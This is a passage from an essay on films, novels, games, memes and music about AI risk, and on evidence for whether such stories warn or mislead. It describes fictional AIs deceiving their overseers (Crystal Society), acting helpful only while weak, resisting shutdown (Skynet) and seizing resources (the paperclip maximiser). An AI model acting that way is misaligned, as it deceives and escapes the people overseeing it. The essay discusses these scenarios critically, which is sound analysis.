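*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short film of about eight minutes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large risks. It opens with a fictional product launch, where a man shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into a dummy's skull. He tells the audience that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. News reports then show unknown attackers murdering senators from one party, and later students who had shared a political video. Russell appears at the end to say that the component technologies already exist and that there is still time to prevent the future shown in the film.

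The institute put *Slaughterbots* online and showed it to diplomats at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The film's one idea is that software removes the need for soldiers. A massacre once required many people to agree to take part, and any of them could refuse or tell others. With weapons that choose their own targets, a handful of people could carry one out anonymously. *Slaughterbots* is unusual among works about AI because it has a specific remedy, a ban on such weapons.

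Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, objected in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the film's story depends on governments mass-producing weapons for murdering civilians, on terrorists getting hold of them, and on nobody developing a defence against small drones. Russell and three colleagues disputed this in the same magazine. Because the film is about misuse, a viewer could support a ban without ever thinking about superintelligence.

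Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film *Writing Doom* (2024) won the grand prize in the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Imagined contest. It takes place almost entirely in one room, where the writers of a television drama have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. They raise the objections most people would, such as why a machine would want to hurt anyone and why nobody would just switch it off. A newcomer who knows about AI research answers them.

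The setting works well because television writers need a villain with a motive. They naturally suggest hatred or a wish to be free, and the newcomer can explain why an AI would need neither. They also find that the subject is awkward for drama, because heroes have little to do against a far cleverer enemy. Shepherd avoids that problem by never showing the AI. But the film is mostly people explaining things to one another, and a viewer who would avoid a lecture may avoid this too. Researchers have since tested both short films on audiences.

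### Two novels

Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free online between 2010 and 2015. It has 122 chapters and more than 600,000 words. In his version, Harry's aunt marries an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at the school of magic knowing about experiments, probability and the ways people fool themselves. He tries to work out the laws of magic by testing them.

The book contains no AI. It relates to AI risk mainly through habits of thought, such as taking a danger seriously before anyone else does and refusing to believe something just because it is comfortable. A few scenes have closer parallels, though most readers could enjoy them without thinking of computers. A magic mirror bears a backwards inscription that reads "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, which he once proposed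 as a goal for a superintelligence. Near the end, other characters bind Harry with a magical vow not to destroy the world, because he has become powerful enough to do it by accident.

The narrator of Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016), the first book of a trilogy, is Face, one of several minds that share a robot called Socrates. Scientists believe Socrates is a single AI. Each mind has one purpose. One wants knowledge, another wants safety, and Face wants humans to know and admire it. The minds bargain over what the robot will do next and hide their existence from the scientists.

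Face is charming and studies people closely, but it cares about them only as a source of admiration, so it is kind only as long as kindness gets it admired. The novel clearly shows a misaligned AI behaving well for its own reasons, and shows it from the AI's point of view, which is hard to do in a film. A reader who identifies with Face will want it to succeed in deceiving the scientists. That could teach the reader a good deal about how such a system might reason, or leave them fonder of it than Harms would like.

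The technology in *Crystal Society* has dated. When Harms began writing about AI, natural conversation with a computer was still science fiction. The novel's minds have purposes that fit in a sentence, whereas today's chatbots learned from enormous amounts of human text and nobody can directly inspect what goals, if any, they have. Harms now complains that almost no fiction is grounded in the AI that exists, and that the machine in most stories acts "basically like a weird human". He wrote *Red Heart*, a later novel about China and AGI, partly to fill this gap, but doubts that it is the great AI novel he is hoping for.

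Both books have a reputation for drawing people into work on AI safety, which Harms uses as evidence for the power of fiction. *Methods of Rationality* also found readers outside that small field. It was among the most widely discussed Harry Potter stories on the largest fan fiction site, volunteers translated it into many languages, and a Russian crowdfunding campaign in 2018 paid for about 21,000 printed sets. But these readers came for Harry Potter, and they could not have learned from the text that its author was worried about AI. *Crystal Society* explains the danger well, but its audience consists largely of people who went looking for a novel about AI.

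### An album and a winter festival

On 1 April 2024, the team behind LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, released an album called *I Have Been a Good Bing* under the name the Fooming Shoggoths. ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself out of human reach, and a shoggoth is a monster discussed below.) They made the music with Suno, a program that generates songs, and took most of the lyrics from essays, poems and posts familiar to the forum's regular readers.

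The title comes from an incident in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user that the year was still 2022, told him he had not been a good user, and said it had been a good Bing. The song "Moloch" draws on Scott Alexander's essay about competition that forces everyone towards a result nobody wants, which is how many people see the race between AI companies. "AGI and the EMH" sets to music an economic argument that interest rates would be higher if investors expected AGI soon.

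The album is close to useless as a warning. An outsider would hear a catchy song about interest rates and not know why anyone had made it. The team put the album on the ordinary streaming services, where outsiders could find it, but there is little sign that many did. It probably wasn't meant for them, since it appeared on April Fools' Day and its jokes work only for people who had read the essays.

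Raymond Arnold started the Secular Solstice in New York in 2011 as a winter holiday for people who don't believe in God, many of them readers of LessWrong, and groups in other cities took it up. People sing together as the room goes from light to dark and back. Somebody gives a speech about death or loss when the room is darkest, and the later songs are about a better future.

Few of the songs are about AI. Arnold's "Brighter Than Today", the best known, begins with a cold and angry woman in prehistory who strikes a stone until it sparks. The song later claims that people have improved their lives by their own efforts and can do so again. "The X Days of X-Risk" parodies "The Twelve Days of Christmas" by listing threats to humanity. AI comes up more often in the speeches. Some attendees work on AI for a living.

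A chance visitor would learn that the singers fear for the future and love what people have achieved, but not why they worry about AI in particular. The largest gatherings draw hundreds of people, mostly members of the community and their friends. The songs may help these people continue with frightening work, which would matter to AI risk even if no outsider's opinion changed.

### The shoggoth with a smiley face

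Two images from the same community have spread much more widely than its songs. In December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two identical monsters covered in eyes and tentacles. The first stood for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and the second, which wore a small yellow smiley face, stood for the same model after further training. The monsters are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), where an ancient race creates them as slaves and they eventually rebel.

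Chatbot developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, including textbooks, arguments, love letters and threats. To do this well, the model has to be able to write like almost anyone. At this stage it doesn't reliably answer questions, and may respond to one with more questions. The developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, until it usually responds as a polite assistant. The drawing shows the model from the first stage as a monster, and the effect of the later training as a smiley face.

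The drawing is accurate in several ways. In 2022, the second stage of training used a tiny fraction of the computing power of the first. The polite assistant is one of many characters a model can produce, and users have often found prompts that bring out others. Politeness is also weak evidence about what happens inside the model, because training rewards answers that people like without anyone checking how the model arrived at them.

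But the later training changes the same network that did the predicting, so the assistant isn't a removable mask over a second creature. It's also far from clear that the original model wants anything. A system that can write a murderer's confession or a nun's diary equally well has no obvious plan of its own, but the drawing makes it look as if it is hiding one. The tentacles also suggest something wholly alien, although the model learned nearly everything it knows from human beings.

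The picture is also out of date. Developers now do much more training in which a model practises coding and other long tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Neither the monster nor the smile represents this training, which may well produce something like goals.

Tetraspace told Kevin Roose of The New York Times in 2023 that the drawing was not meant to say the model is evil. Lovecraft's creatures are dangerous because they are indifferent to people and their priorities make no sense to us. This is a fair description of how misalignment might look, but few people who see the drawing will also see the explanation. Roose's article brought the image to a general audience after people at AI companies had already begun sharing it as a joke about their own products.

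### Paperclips

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which eventually turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips or machines for making them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known early version in 2003. The story combines two ideas. The first is that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still have a goal that people find stupid, because being good at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals it has. The second is that power is useful for almost any goal, as Ladish says in *The AI Doc*.

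A numerical example illustrates the second idea. Suppose the AI ranks its plans by the expected number of paperclips. One plan is to run a factory, leave people alone, and make a billion paperclips for certain. The other is to try to seize all the metal on Earth, with a 10% chance of making a million billion paperclips and a 90% chance of making none. The expected number for the second plan is 10% of a million billion, or 100,000 times as many as the factory makes. The AI therefore chooses the second plan, although it will probably fail. Human deaths don't count against the plan because the AI counts only paperclips.

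Giving an AI a smaller goal doesn't solve the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain it counted correctly. Even if it is 99.99% sure, it can raise that figure by counting again, and then by building better instruments. Unless the goal includes a reason to stop, any spare resource is worth using to check the count.

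The paperclip image is memorable because a paperclip is so harmless, and it has an advantage over Skynet in that the AI is hard to mistake for a villain. But it makes the problem look like a foolish instruction, and people sensibly reply that nobody would give a powerful machine such an order, or that a clever machine would know what its owner meant. A clever machine probably would know, but the worry is that it might not care, because developers train a modern AI instead of writing a goal into it, and they can't check directly which goal, if any, the training has produced. Yudkowsky, who also used the example early on, has said that he had in mind an AI that ends up wanting tiny shapes nobody asked for, an idea missing from the popular version with its factory and careless owner.

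It also assumes a machine that maximises a single quantity with perfect consistency. Present systems, by contrast, respond to many considerations at once, often contradict themselves, and can usually explain why turning people into paperclips would be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether further training will make them more like maximisers.

*Universal Paperclips* (2017), a free browser game by the designer Frank Lantz, casts the player as an AI that makes paperclips. It begins with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells paperclips, buys wire, adjusts the price and pays for machines that make more. Humans gradually grant the AI "trust", which the player spends on processors and memory, and the AI can earn more trust through good deeds such as curing cancer. Eventually the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones. The sales figures then disappear because there are no more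 customers, while the paperclip count keeps rising.

From there the player turns the Earth's matter into wire and sends out probes that copy themselves across space. Some of the copies abandon the goal of making paperclips, and the player has to fight them. The game ends when the whole universe has become paperclips, about 3 followed by 55 zeros. The player can take the AI itself apart to make the last few.

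Unlike an essay, Lantz's game lets players do all this themselves. They act without ill will, because the number is going up and the next upgrade is close, and many notice the missing humans only afterwards. The "trust" points also reflect a real fear, that an AI would behave helpfully only while it was weak. The game is misleading in how smoothly everything goes. No one in it becomes suspicious, refuses to grant more trust or tries to switch the AI off, so humanity loses without making any decision that a player could imagine making differently.

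The game has almost no pictures, but Wired reported that 450,000 people had played it in the first 11 days, most of them to the end. That is about four times the estimated cinema audience for *The AI Doc*, and the game takes several hours to finish.

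## The case for using entertainment to warn about AI

Many people who worry about AI risk think a good film or novel could do more than another report. They have several reasons, and it's possible to accept one and reject the rest. For instance, a film might reach millions of people without teaching them anything, and a novel might change a few readers' careers even if few people finish it.

### Reaching people who don't read reports

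The simplest argument is that people like stories. The novelist Max Harms observes that readers can get through a long thriller in a weekend, but most will never read that much dry non-fiction in one go. He has met many laypeople who finished *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that tells the race to superintelligence as a story, but would never have got through a technical paper half as long. Some of the people a story reaches also have more influence than others. Harms gives the example of Ronald Reagan, who watched the hacker film *WarGames* in 1983 and ordered a review of computer security.

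*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that a well-made blockbuster may be the only way to change public opinion. The writer thinks that most people worry about deepfakes, personal data, biased algorithms and jobs, and know of extinction from AI only through *The Terminator*, which they dismiss as silly. The writer also says that experts had argued for slowing AI down without success, as there had been no six-month pause and companies were spending billions to reach superintelligence first.

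"The only way" is too strong, as the writer partly admits at the end. The failure of expert advocacy doesn't show that a film would succeed, and a real accident might change opinion faster than either advocacy or film. The claim about what the public believes may also be out of date, since in 2026 some critics of *Artificial* thought nearly everyone already feared AI.

The best evidence that entertainment can bring AI warnings to a large audience is a YouTube video that tells the story of *AI 2027*, made by 80,000 Hours (2025), a non-profit that gives career advice. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and the video had 8.9 million by December 2025. The team thinks the story kept people watching, but it also credits the cinematic look, a charming presenter, the topic, and a newsletter that went to 500,000 people. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, which is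 a long time for a warning about superintelligence but only 29% of the video.

A cinema film is riskier. One commenter on the blockbuster post had heard that alignment research had about $150 million to spend in total, which a single blockbuster could use up. A second commenter replied that Hollywood is the obvious source of money and pointed to two films about misalignment already in production. Another forum writer, who had suggested realistic fiction about AI, thought it very unlikely to be worth the effort, partly because it is harder to make a plausible plot exciting.

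### Showing how it could happen

People who hear that a superintelligence might kill everyone may lose interest if they can't think of a way it could do so. In *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, a forum user who was sympathetic to the cause admitted to having this difficulty and had noticed it in colleagues, friends and family. The user asked for scenarios of about 500 words that explained what the AI was for, why people had thought it worth releasing, and how its goals went wrong. A plot has to answer questions like these. A screenwriter has to decide how an AI "gains control of infrastructure", including details such as who gave it the password, while an essayist can leave them out.

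The blockbuster post applies the same idea to speed. People find exponential growth hard to grasp and tend to assume life will go on much as before. The proposed film therefore starts with the clumsy chatbots of mid-2025 and builds very slowly, and the world ends only in the last few minutes.

Suppose an AI's abilities double every ten minutes of a two-hour film. After an hour, they have reached only 1/64 of their final level, and half of the growth takes place in the last ten minutes, which is why the ending should come so late. Viewers who spent the first hour thinking nothing much was happening would feel their mistake in a way that a graph can't easily produce.

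The means of destruction should be familiar too. In one version, people grow used to drones doing dull jobs, and then somebody connects the drones to the latest AI models. The writer does not want a scene of a professor explaining theory at a blackboard.

Harms adds that a novelist can assume an answer to a disputed question. Researchers disagree about whether some of today's models want power or are only playing a role. A novelist can assume that the models do want power and explore what follows, as physicists do in thought experiments. This is a good way to explain an idea, but the reader learns only what would happen if the assumption were true.

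Another advantage on Harms's list relies on a reasoning error. People often find a detailed story more likely than a general statement, although each added detail can only make it less likely. If a plot has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has a 33% chance of happening. A viewer may still find it easier to believe than the general claim that AI could somehow cause a catastrophe. Harms has been misled by a detailed story himself. He once assured someone at a party that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World, because he had read it in a science fiction novel.

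A reply to the request for examples raises a related problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate how likely the futures that make good stories are, when most of the danger may lie in other futures. A film could therefore convince people that AI is dangerous but lead them to watch for the wrong danger. Harms suggests that writers draw attention to what they are unsure of and let readers think about it before the story gives its own answer.

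### Making the danger felt

The blockbuster proposal relies heavily on fear. The writer argues that most people want to reach old age and want their grandchildren to do the same, so the film should show practical ways AI could kill them and their children. The writer's main precedent is *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war.

The assumption is that probabilities don't move people, because a 5% chance of extinction is much harder to picture than a family trying to get out of a city. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which reports an experiment with 1,794 people, likewise recommends vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. Harms would use jokes and glamour as well as fear. He thinks a good joke is more memorable than any statistical analysis, and that far more people respond to how something feels than to an argument from data.

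Harms also thinks that fiction makes people less defensive. Several characters in his novel *Red Heart* are Chinese communists, and he could explore their views without stopping to refute them because they were only characters. The reader of an essay may instead decide that its author is an opponent and start arguing back. This is plausible, but Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a small average advantage over other kinds of message.

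It may also disappear if the audience notices the lesson. One of Harms's readers objected that fiction persuades best when it isn't openly trying to, and gave Soviet and Chinese propaganda films as examples of how badly open persuasion can go. The reader added that many people find *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* too preachy.

That is a difficulty for the blockbuster, because the writer wants it to cover limits on computing power, reporting rules and compulsory testing before release. Leaving these out might send viewers home terrified and with no idea what to ask for, but including them could turn the film into the lecture it was supposed to replace. A commenter on the post had the opposite complaint about *That Alien Message*, a short animated film, finding its message not explicit enough, so probably no amount of explanation would suit both people. The commenter also objected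 that the film was set outside our reality, with nobody for viewers to identify with or feel protective of.

### Giving people something to refer to

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* gave English the words "doublethink", "thoughtcrime" and "memory hole", and Harms notes that politicians still cite the book. People who have never read it can use these words to criticise a government and expect others to understand. English has no equally familiar word for an AI that behaves well only while people can switch it off.

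Tristan Harris hopes for something similar from *The AI Doc*. He told the Associated Press that humanity's only chance of avoiding an "antihuman future" was "collective clarity" about where it was heading. He compares the film to *An Inconvenient Truth* and wants people to watch it with their friends, church groups and colleagues. Diane Becker, one of the producers of *The AI Doc*, said the best part of seeing it in a cinema is that people want to talk afterwards.

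For this argument to work, many people have to see the film, and they also have to know that others have seen it. A legislator who privately fears superintelligence may say nothing if she expects voters to laugh. If everybody has seen the same film, she can mention it in a speech and they will know what she means. The blockbuster post describes a scenario in which late-night hosts and journalists discuss AI risk for weeks, and the Chinese government even comes to the bargaining table because it can see that Americans are really afraid.

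Harris thinks that if 99% of people understood the basics, they would say it "doesn't sound good". His film is evidence against this, since Peter Diamandis and Beff Jezos understand the basics and are enthusiastic. Some disagreement over AI is about values and forecasts, and giving everyone the same information won't remove it.

The audience also has to be enormous. In its first two weeks in American cinemas, *The AI Doc* sold about one ticket for every 3,000 Americans. Somebody who saw it there would rarely meet another viewer by chance, although streaming has presumably made this more likely. *The Terminator* is already famous enough, but the blockbuster's proposer wants film-makers to forget it entirely. Harms worries that another story will reach that audience first. If nobody writes a good one soon, he says, the next big hit about AI may be about hippy robots that shut down their factories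 and wander off into the woods.

### Readers who changed career

The last argument is that entertainment could draw people into AI safety research. The field is small, so a novel that brought in ten good researchers might be worth writing even if it had no effect on anyone else.

Harms reports that people say *Methods of Rationality* was central to three researchers' paths into the field: Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász. The novel doesn't discuss AI risk, so its readers have to learn about that elsewhere. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks the novel may be the best way to make someone want to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long and initially forbidding series of essays on reasoning. He says he got "sucked in", and he later had a set of the book printed for his younger brother, who was about to start college.

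Sonia Joseph also discovered the author's arguments about AI through the novel. According to *Silicon Valley's Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, an article in Bloomberg Businessweek, she first read it at 14, read it four times in her teens, and looked for his other writing. *Crystal Society* is a more direct example. One reader told Harms that the trilogy was a major reason they became concerned about AI safety, and that it led them to Bostrom's work.

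Nanda himself describes a smaller role for the novel. He has said it holds a very special place in his heart, but he mentions it together with LessWrong and a university society for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Even after all this, he was planning to go into finance. The novel may have been necessary, or it may have been one of several things that appealed to a young man already inclined that way. Probably nobody, including Nanda, can tell which.

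Harms is careful about this too. He suspects that his love of *Dune* and his enthusiasm for technology that transforms humanity might both come from an inborn disposition. He also doubts the common claim that *Methods of Rationality* did more than the Sequences to build the community around LessWrong. He himself came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, not his fiction.

Testimony also can't show what share of a work's audience it recruited or put off, however much testimony is collected. Suppose 40 researchers say that a novel brought them into the field (the numbers here are invented). They would say the same thing whether 4,000 people had read it, which is one recruit per 100 readers, or 400,000, which is one per 10,000. Another thousand readers might have disliked the hero and dismissed AI risk as a subject for cranks, but they would be missing from the testimony because only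 people who entered the field are asked what led them there.

This also affects the most striking anecdote in the discussion of Harms's essay. At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, somebody asked who was there because of *Methods of Rationality*, and half the group said they were. That is impressive for one novel, but the readers it had no effect on weren't at the reunion to be counted.

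Open Philanthropy, a large funder in this area, collected such stories more systematically in 2020. It asked 217 people who were doing or considering work on the long-term future how they had first met effective altruism or related ideas. *Methods of Rationality* was common enough to have its own category, but personal contact was the most common answer, and about 36% of first encounters involved another person. If a friend casually recommended the novel and the respondent loved it, Open Philanthropy credited the novel, not the friend. The median age at first encounter was 20, which suggests that a story for teenagers could be well timed. But the funder's advisers had picked out these people as promising, so the survey can't show how many readers a novel fails to recruit.

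In one case, the full list of recipients exists. Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, reported having contact details for 1,500 present and former students who had received printed copies of the novel after winning science or mathematics competitions. More than 60 were medallists at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. Almost nobody had followed up with them. A survey comparing them with winners from the years before the gifts began would be far better evidence than personal stories, though it would test the effect of giving free books to exceptionally able students, not the effect of fiction in general.

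### What a minute of attention costs

Campaigners with limited money need to know whether entertainment is a better use of it than the alternatives. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), is a first attempt to answer this. Both work with Manifund, a funder whose popular projects include AI safety videos, so they had a practical interest in the question and may have hoped for a favorable result.

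They calculate "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" and divide them by the cost in dollars:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. The other three are weights that reflect judgement:

- **Audience** is 1 for a random human being and higher for people with more influence or talent.
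- **Fidelity** measures how well a video conveys something important, with the average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing YouTuber on AI safety, set at 1.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1, depending on how far the message is the one the funder wants people to hear.

For example, Abramovitch knew of about $300,000 in grants for Miles's channel over three years, so he assumed it cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. He estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes, which is 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience gets a weight of 12 and the other two weights are 1, so the result is about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

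By this estimate, good channels produce 150 to 300 such minutes per dollar. A dollar would buy 10 minutes if spent paying people the average global wage to watch, and about 8 if spent promoting a video on YouTube. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if its American audience is given a weight of 3. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* used a similar figure, two hours of attention per dollar, to promote a three-month programme for 20 new video makers.

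The comparison makes the videos look better than it should. Before weighting, Miles's 31.6 minutes are about four times what an advertisement buys, which is good but not astonishing. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the weight of 12. Abramovitch chose it after asking about 50 people, mostly at a community space and a social event in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers. They all named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. If Abramovitch had given Miles the weight of 4 that he gave the channel Rational Animations, the result would have been 126. He also suggests that an audience consisting only of the American president might deserve a weight of a billion, which would make one minute of the president's time count for more than everything Miles has ever made.

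The data were also rough. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* presents the same estimate on another forum. In the discussion there, the maker of The Inside View objected that the figure for his TikTok videos was far too low. He calculated 160 minutes per dollar, while the table listed 18.

Better data wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that watching a video doesn't necessarily change a viewer's mind. Two videos that cost the same and each have 100,000 similar viewers who watch for ten minutes can get the same score, even if one persuades 2,000 people and the other persuades nobody. The formula also counts a devoted fan's hundredth minute as much as a newcomer's first, although the fan has probably stopped learning much. Martin Percy objected that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs or behaviour, and that the estimate really measures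 cost per view.

80,000 Hours admits the same gap. Its *AI 2027* video cost about $160,000, including staff time, or $0.11 per hour watched. Its next video cost $0.39 per hour, so the first may be a poor guide to what more money would buy. The team has no good data on who is watching or whether they do anything differently, and it isn't sure what it wants them to do. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. On that estimate, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between about $0.33 and $33.

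Actions are easier to count than beliefs, and a larger audience doesn't always produce more of them. In May 2025, the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI, the group behind the emailing tool, had 1.4 million views but reportedly led to far fewer emails.

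## The case that AI stories mislead, and the call for different ones

Most critics of AI stories agree that stories are powerful, but object to the ones writers and film-makers tell. Some want less public discussion of extinction, while others fear extinction and want the public to take it seriously.

### The Terminator problem

The Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*, is among those worried that AI stories mislead. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She thinks people imagine a powerful AI as a scheming machine, when real systems have no malevolence or human intent.

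The picture can do harm in two ways. Readers who believe it may treat hatred as the warning sign, and so see no danger in a chatbot that apologises for its mistakes. Readers who find it ridiculous may dismiss the article printed underneath. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* gives an example of such dismissal from the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with fixable concerns about biased content and people who "saw Terminator too many times". The joke lets Green dismiss the second group without saying what is wrong with its argument.

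Javorsky's correction also has a drawback. The Terminator is misleading because an AI can do great damage without being malevolent, but a reader who learns only that AI isn't malevolent could reasonably stop worrying.

Finn (2025), in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, complains instead that "old nightmares", chiefly killer robots and godlike machines, still dominate the public's picture of AI. He founded a centre at Arizona State University that brings science fiction writers together with scientists and policy experts. He allows that these threats may be coming, but thinks people have lost sight of nearer concerns, such as the software that already sifts job candidates and evaluates loan applications. When he and his colleagues classified the AIs in contemporary science fiction, they found that authors often left unclear what the AI could decide for itself, how far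 it extended and who controlled it.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who studied AI narratives together at Cambridge, have shown how wide the range of stories is. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing our humanity |
| A life free of work | Becoming useless |
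| Machines that satisfy every desire | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | The machines turning on us |

The robot uprising is only one of the eight ideas. It is the fear that goes with wanting to dominate other people, a connection most films about uprisings leave out. Cave and Dihal worry that stories about humanlike machines and extreme outcomes can misdirect public debate and regulation. With Kate Coughlan, they put the eight ideas to a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two of the ideas: that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life.

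The best reply to all this is that audiences know they are watching a film. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and another 30 in 2024–25, after ChatGPT appeared. The students were aged 19 to 23, none was taking a scientific or technical degree, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked them to imagine a bad and a good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected.

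For many of the students, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. Of the 60, only two thought science fiction highly realistic and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most said it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to attract an audience.

That shows audiences don't believe everything they see, but it strengthens the other half of the objection. The students tended to place the films' futures a comfortable 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble the plot of a film. If so, *The Terminator* does harm mainly by making sober warnings about losing control of AI sound like fiction.

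Another reply is that people might have discussed AI less without the films. Vice's *We Need to Tell Better Stories About Our AI Future* calls Hollywood's AI plots grossly oversimplified but credits them with starting the conversation about holding AI to account. Nobody can check this, since there is no record of what the public would have thought without the films.

The films' plots also represent AI risk better than the pictures that usually illustrate it. Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, which is close to what researchers fear, and HAL has no body. A newspaper could illustrate an article on AI risk with either scene, but picture editors prefer a metal skeleton, and that choice is part of what the institute objects to.

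### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics would object even to an accurate film about extinction, because they think it would draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article disputing the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". One reply is that a small chance of something terrible can deserve as much attention as a certainty of something bad. But that depends on how small the chance is, and the two sides disagree about this too.

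Good stories may make the problem worse. Chubb, Reed and Cowling, in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed experts about how popular culture depicts AI. One said that the wonderful stories in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books make superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that the easiest risk to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest.

This objection assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that more for one danger leaves less for another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

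The researchers took real news headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not style. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

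The table shows how much the extinction headlines moved the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
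| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three results in the table remained significant: both figures for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm. So the headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing catastrophe, and there was no consistent sign that they cared less about anything else. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

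The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports the critics, and it just missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in June. A calculation from the published figures shows that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall looks unlikely. But the two experiments differed. Half of the people in May were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while everyone in June was in the United States and rated all the statements.

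In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concludes only that talk of long-term risk does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, uses the study to make a stronger claim, that people who worry about one danger tend to worry about others. The rise of 0.18 in February is evidence for this, but the smaller rise in June was not statistically significant after the correction.

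The experiments are a poor test of what years of coverage might do. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, and they have no characters or plot. The control group had also lived through 2023, when warnings of extinction were front-page news. If that coverage had already distracted people, it would have distracted both groups equally, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

People can also remain as concerned as ever about a problem that gets less attention. A study participant can rate two dangers as equally serious, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Finding out whether extinction stories crowd out other subjects there would require counting articles and hearings over several years. Hoes and Gilardi have answered the claim about the public's concern fairly well, but they have hardly addressed the claim about institutions.

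Vicsek and Pinter think their interviews support the critics, because the students' bad futures were full of conscious machines and uprisings, and the students said much less about matters such as biased algorithms. But the interviewers had asked for visions of the long-term future, 50 to 100 years away, and few people would answer that question by describing biased algorithms.

### Flattering the companies and discouraging everyone else

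A film in which AI is powerful enough to end the world might help companies sell AI, since a machine that can outwit humanity can presumably handle routine office work. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* reports that after the college screened *The AI Doc* in May 2026, a panel of its academics agreed that the film amplified the hype and anxiety that bring AI companies investment, contracts and customers. One panelist, Susan Brison, wanted to know about the wealth inequality that the AI race is making worse.

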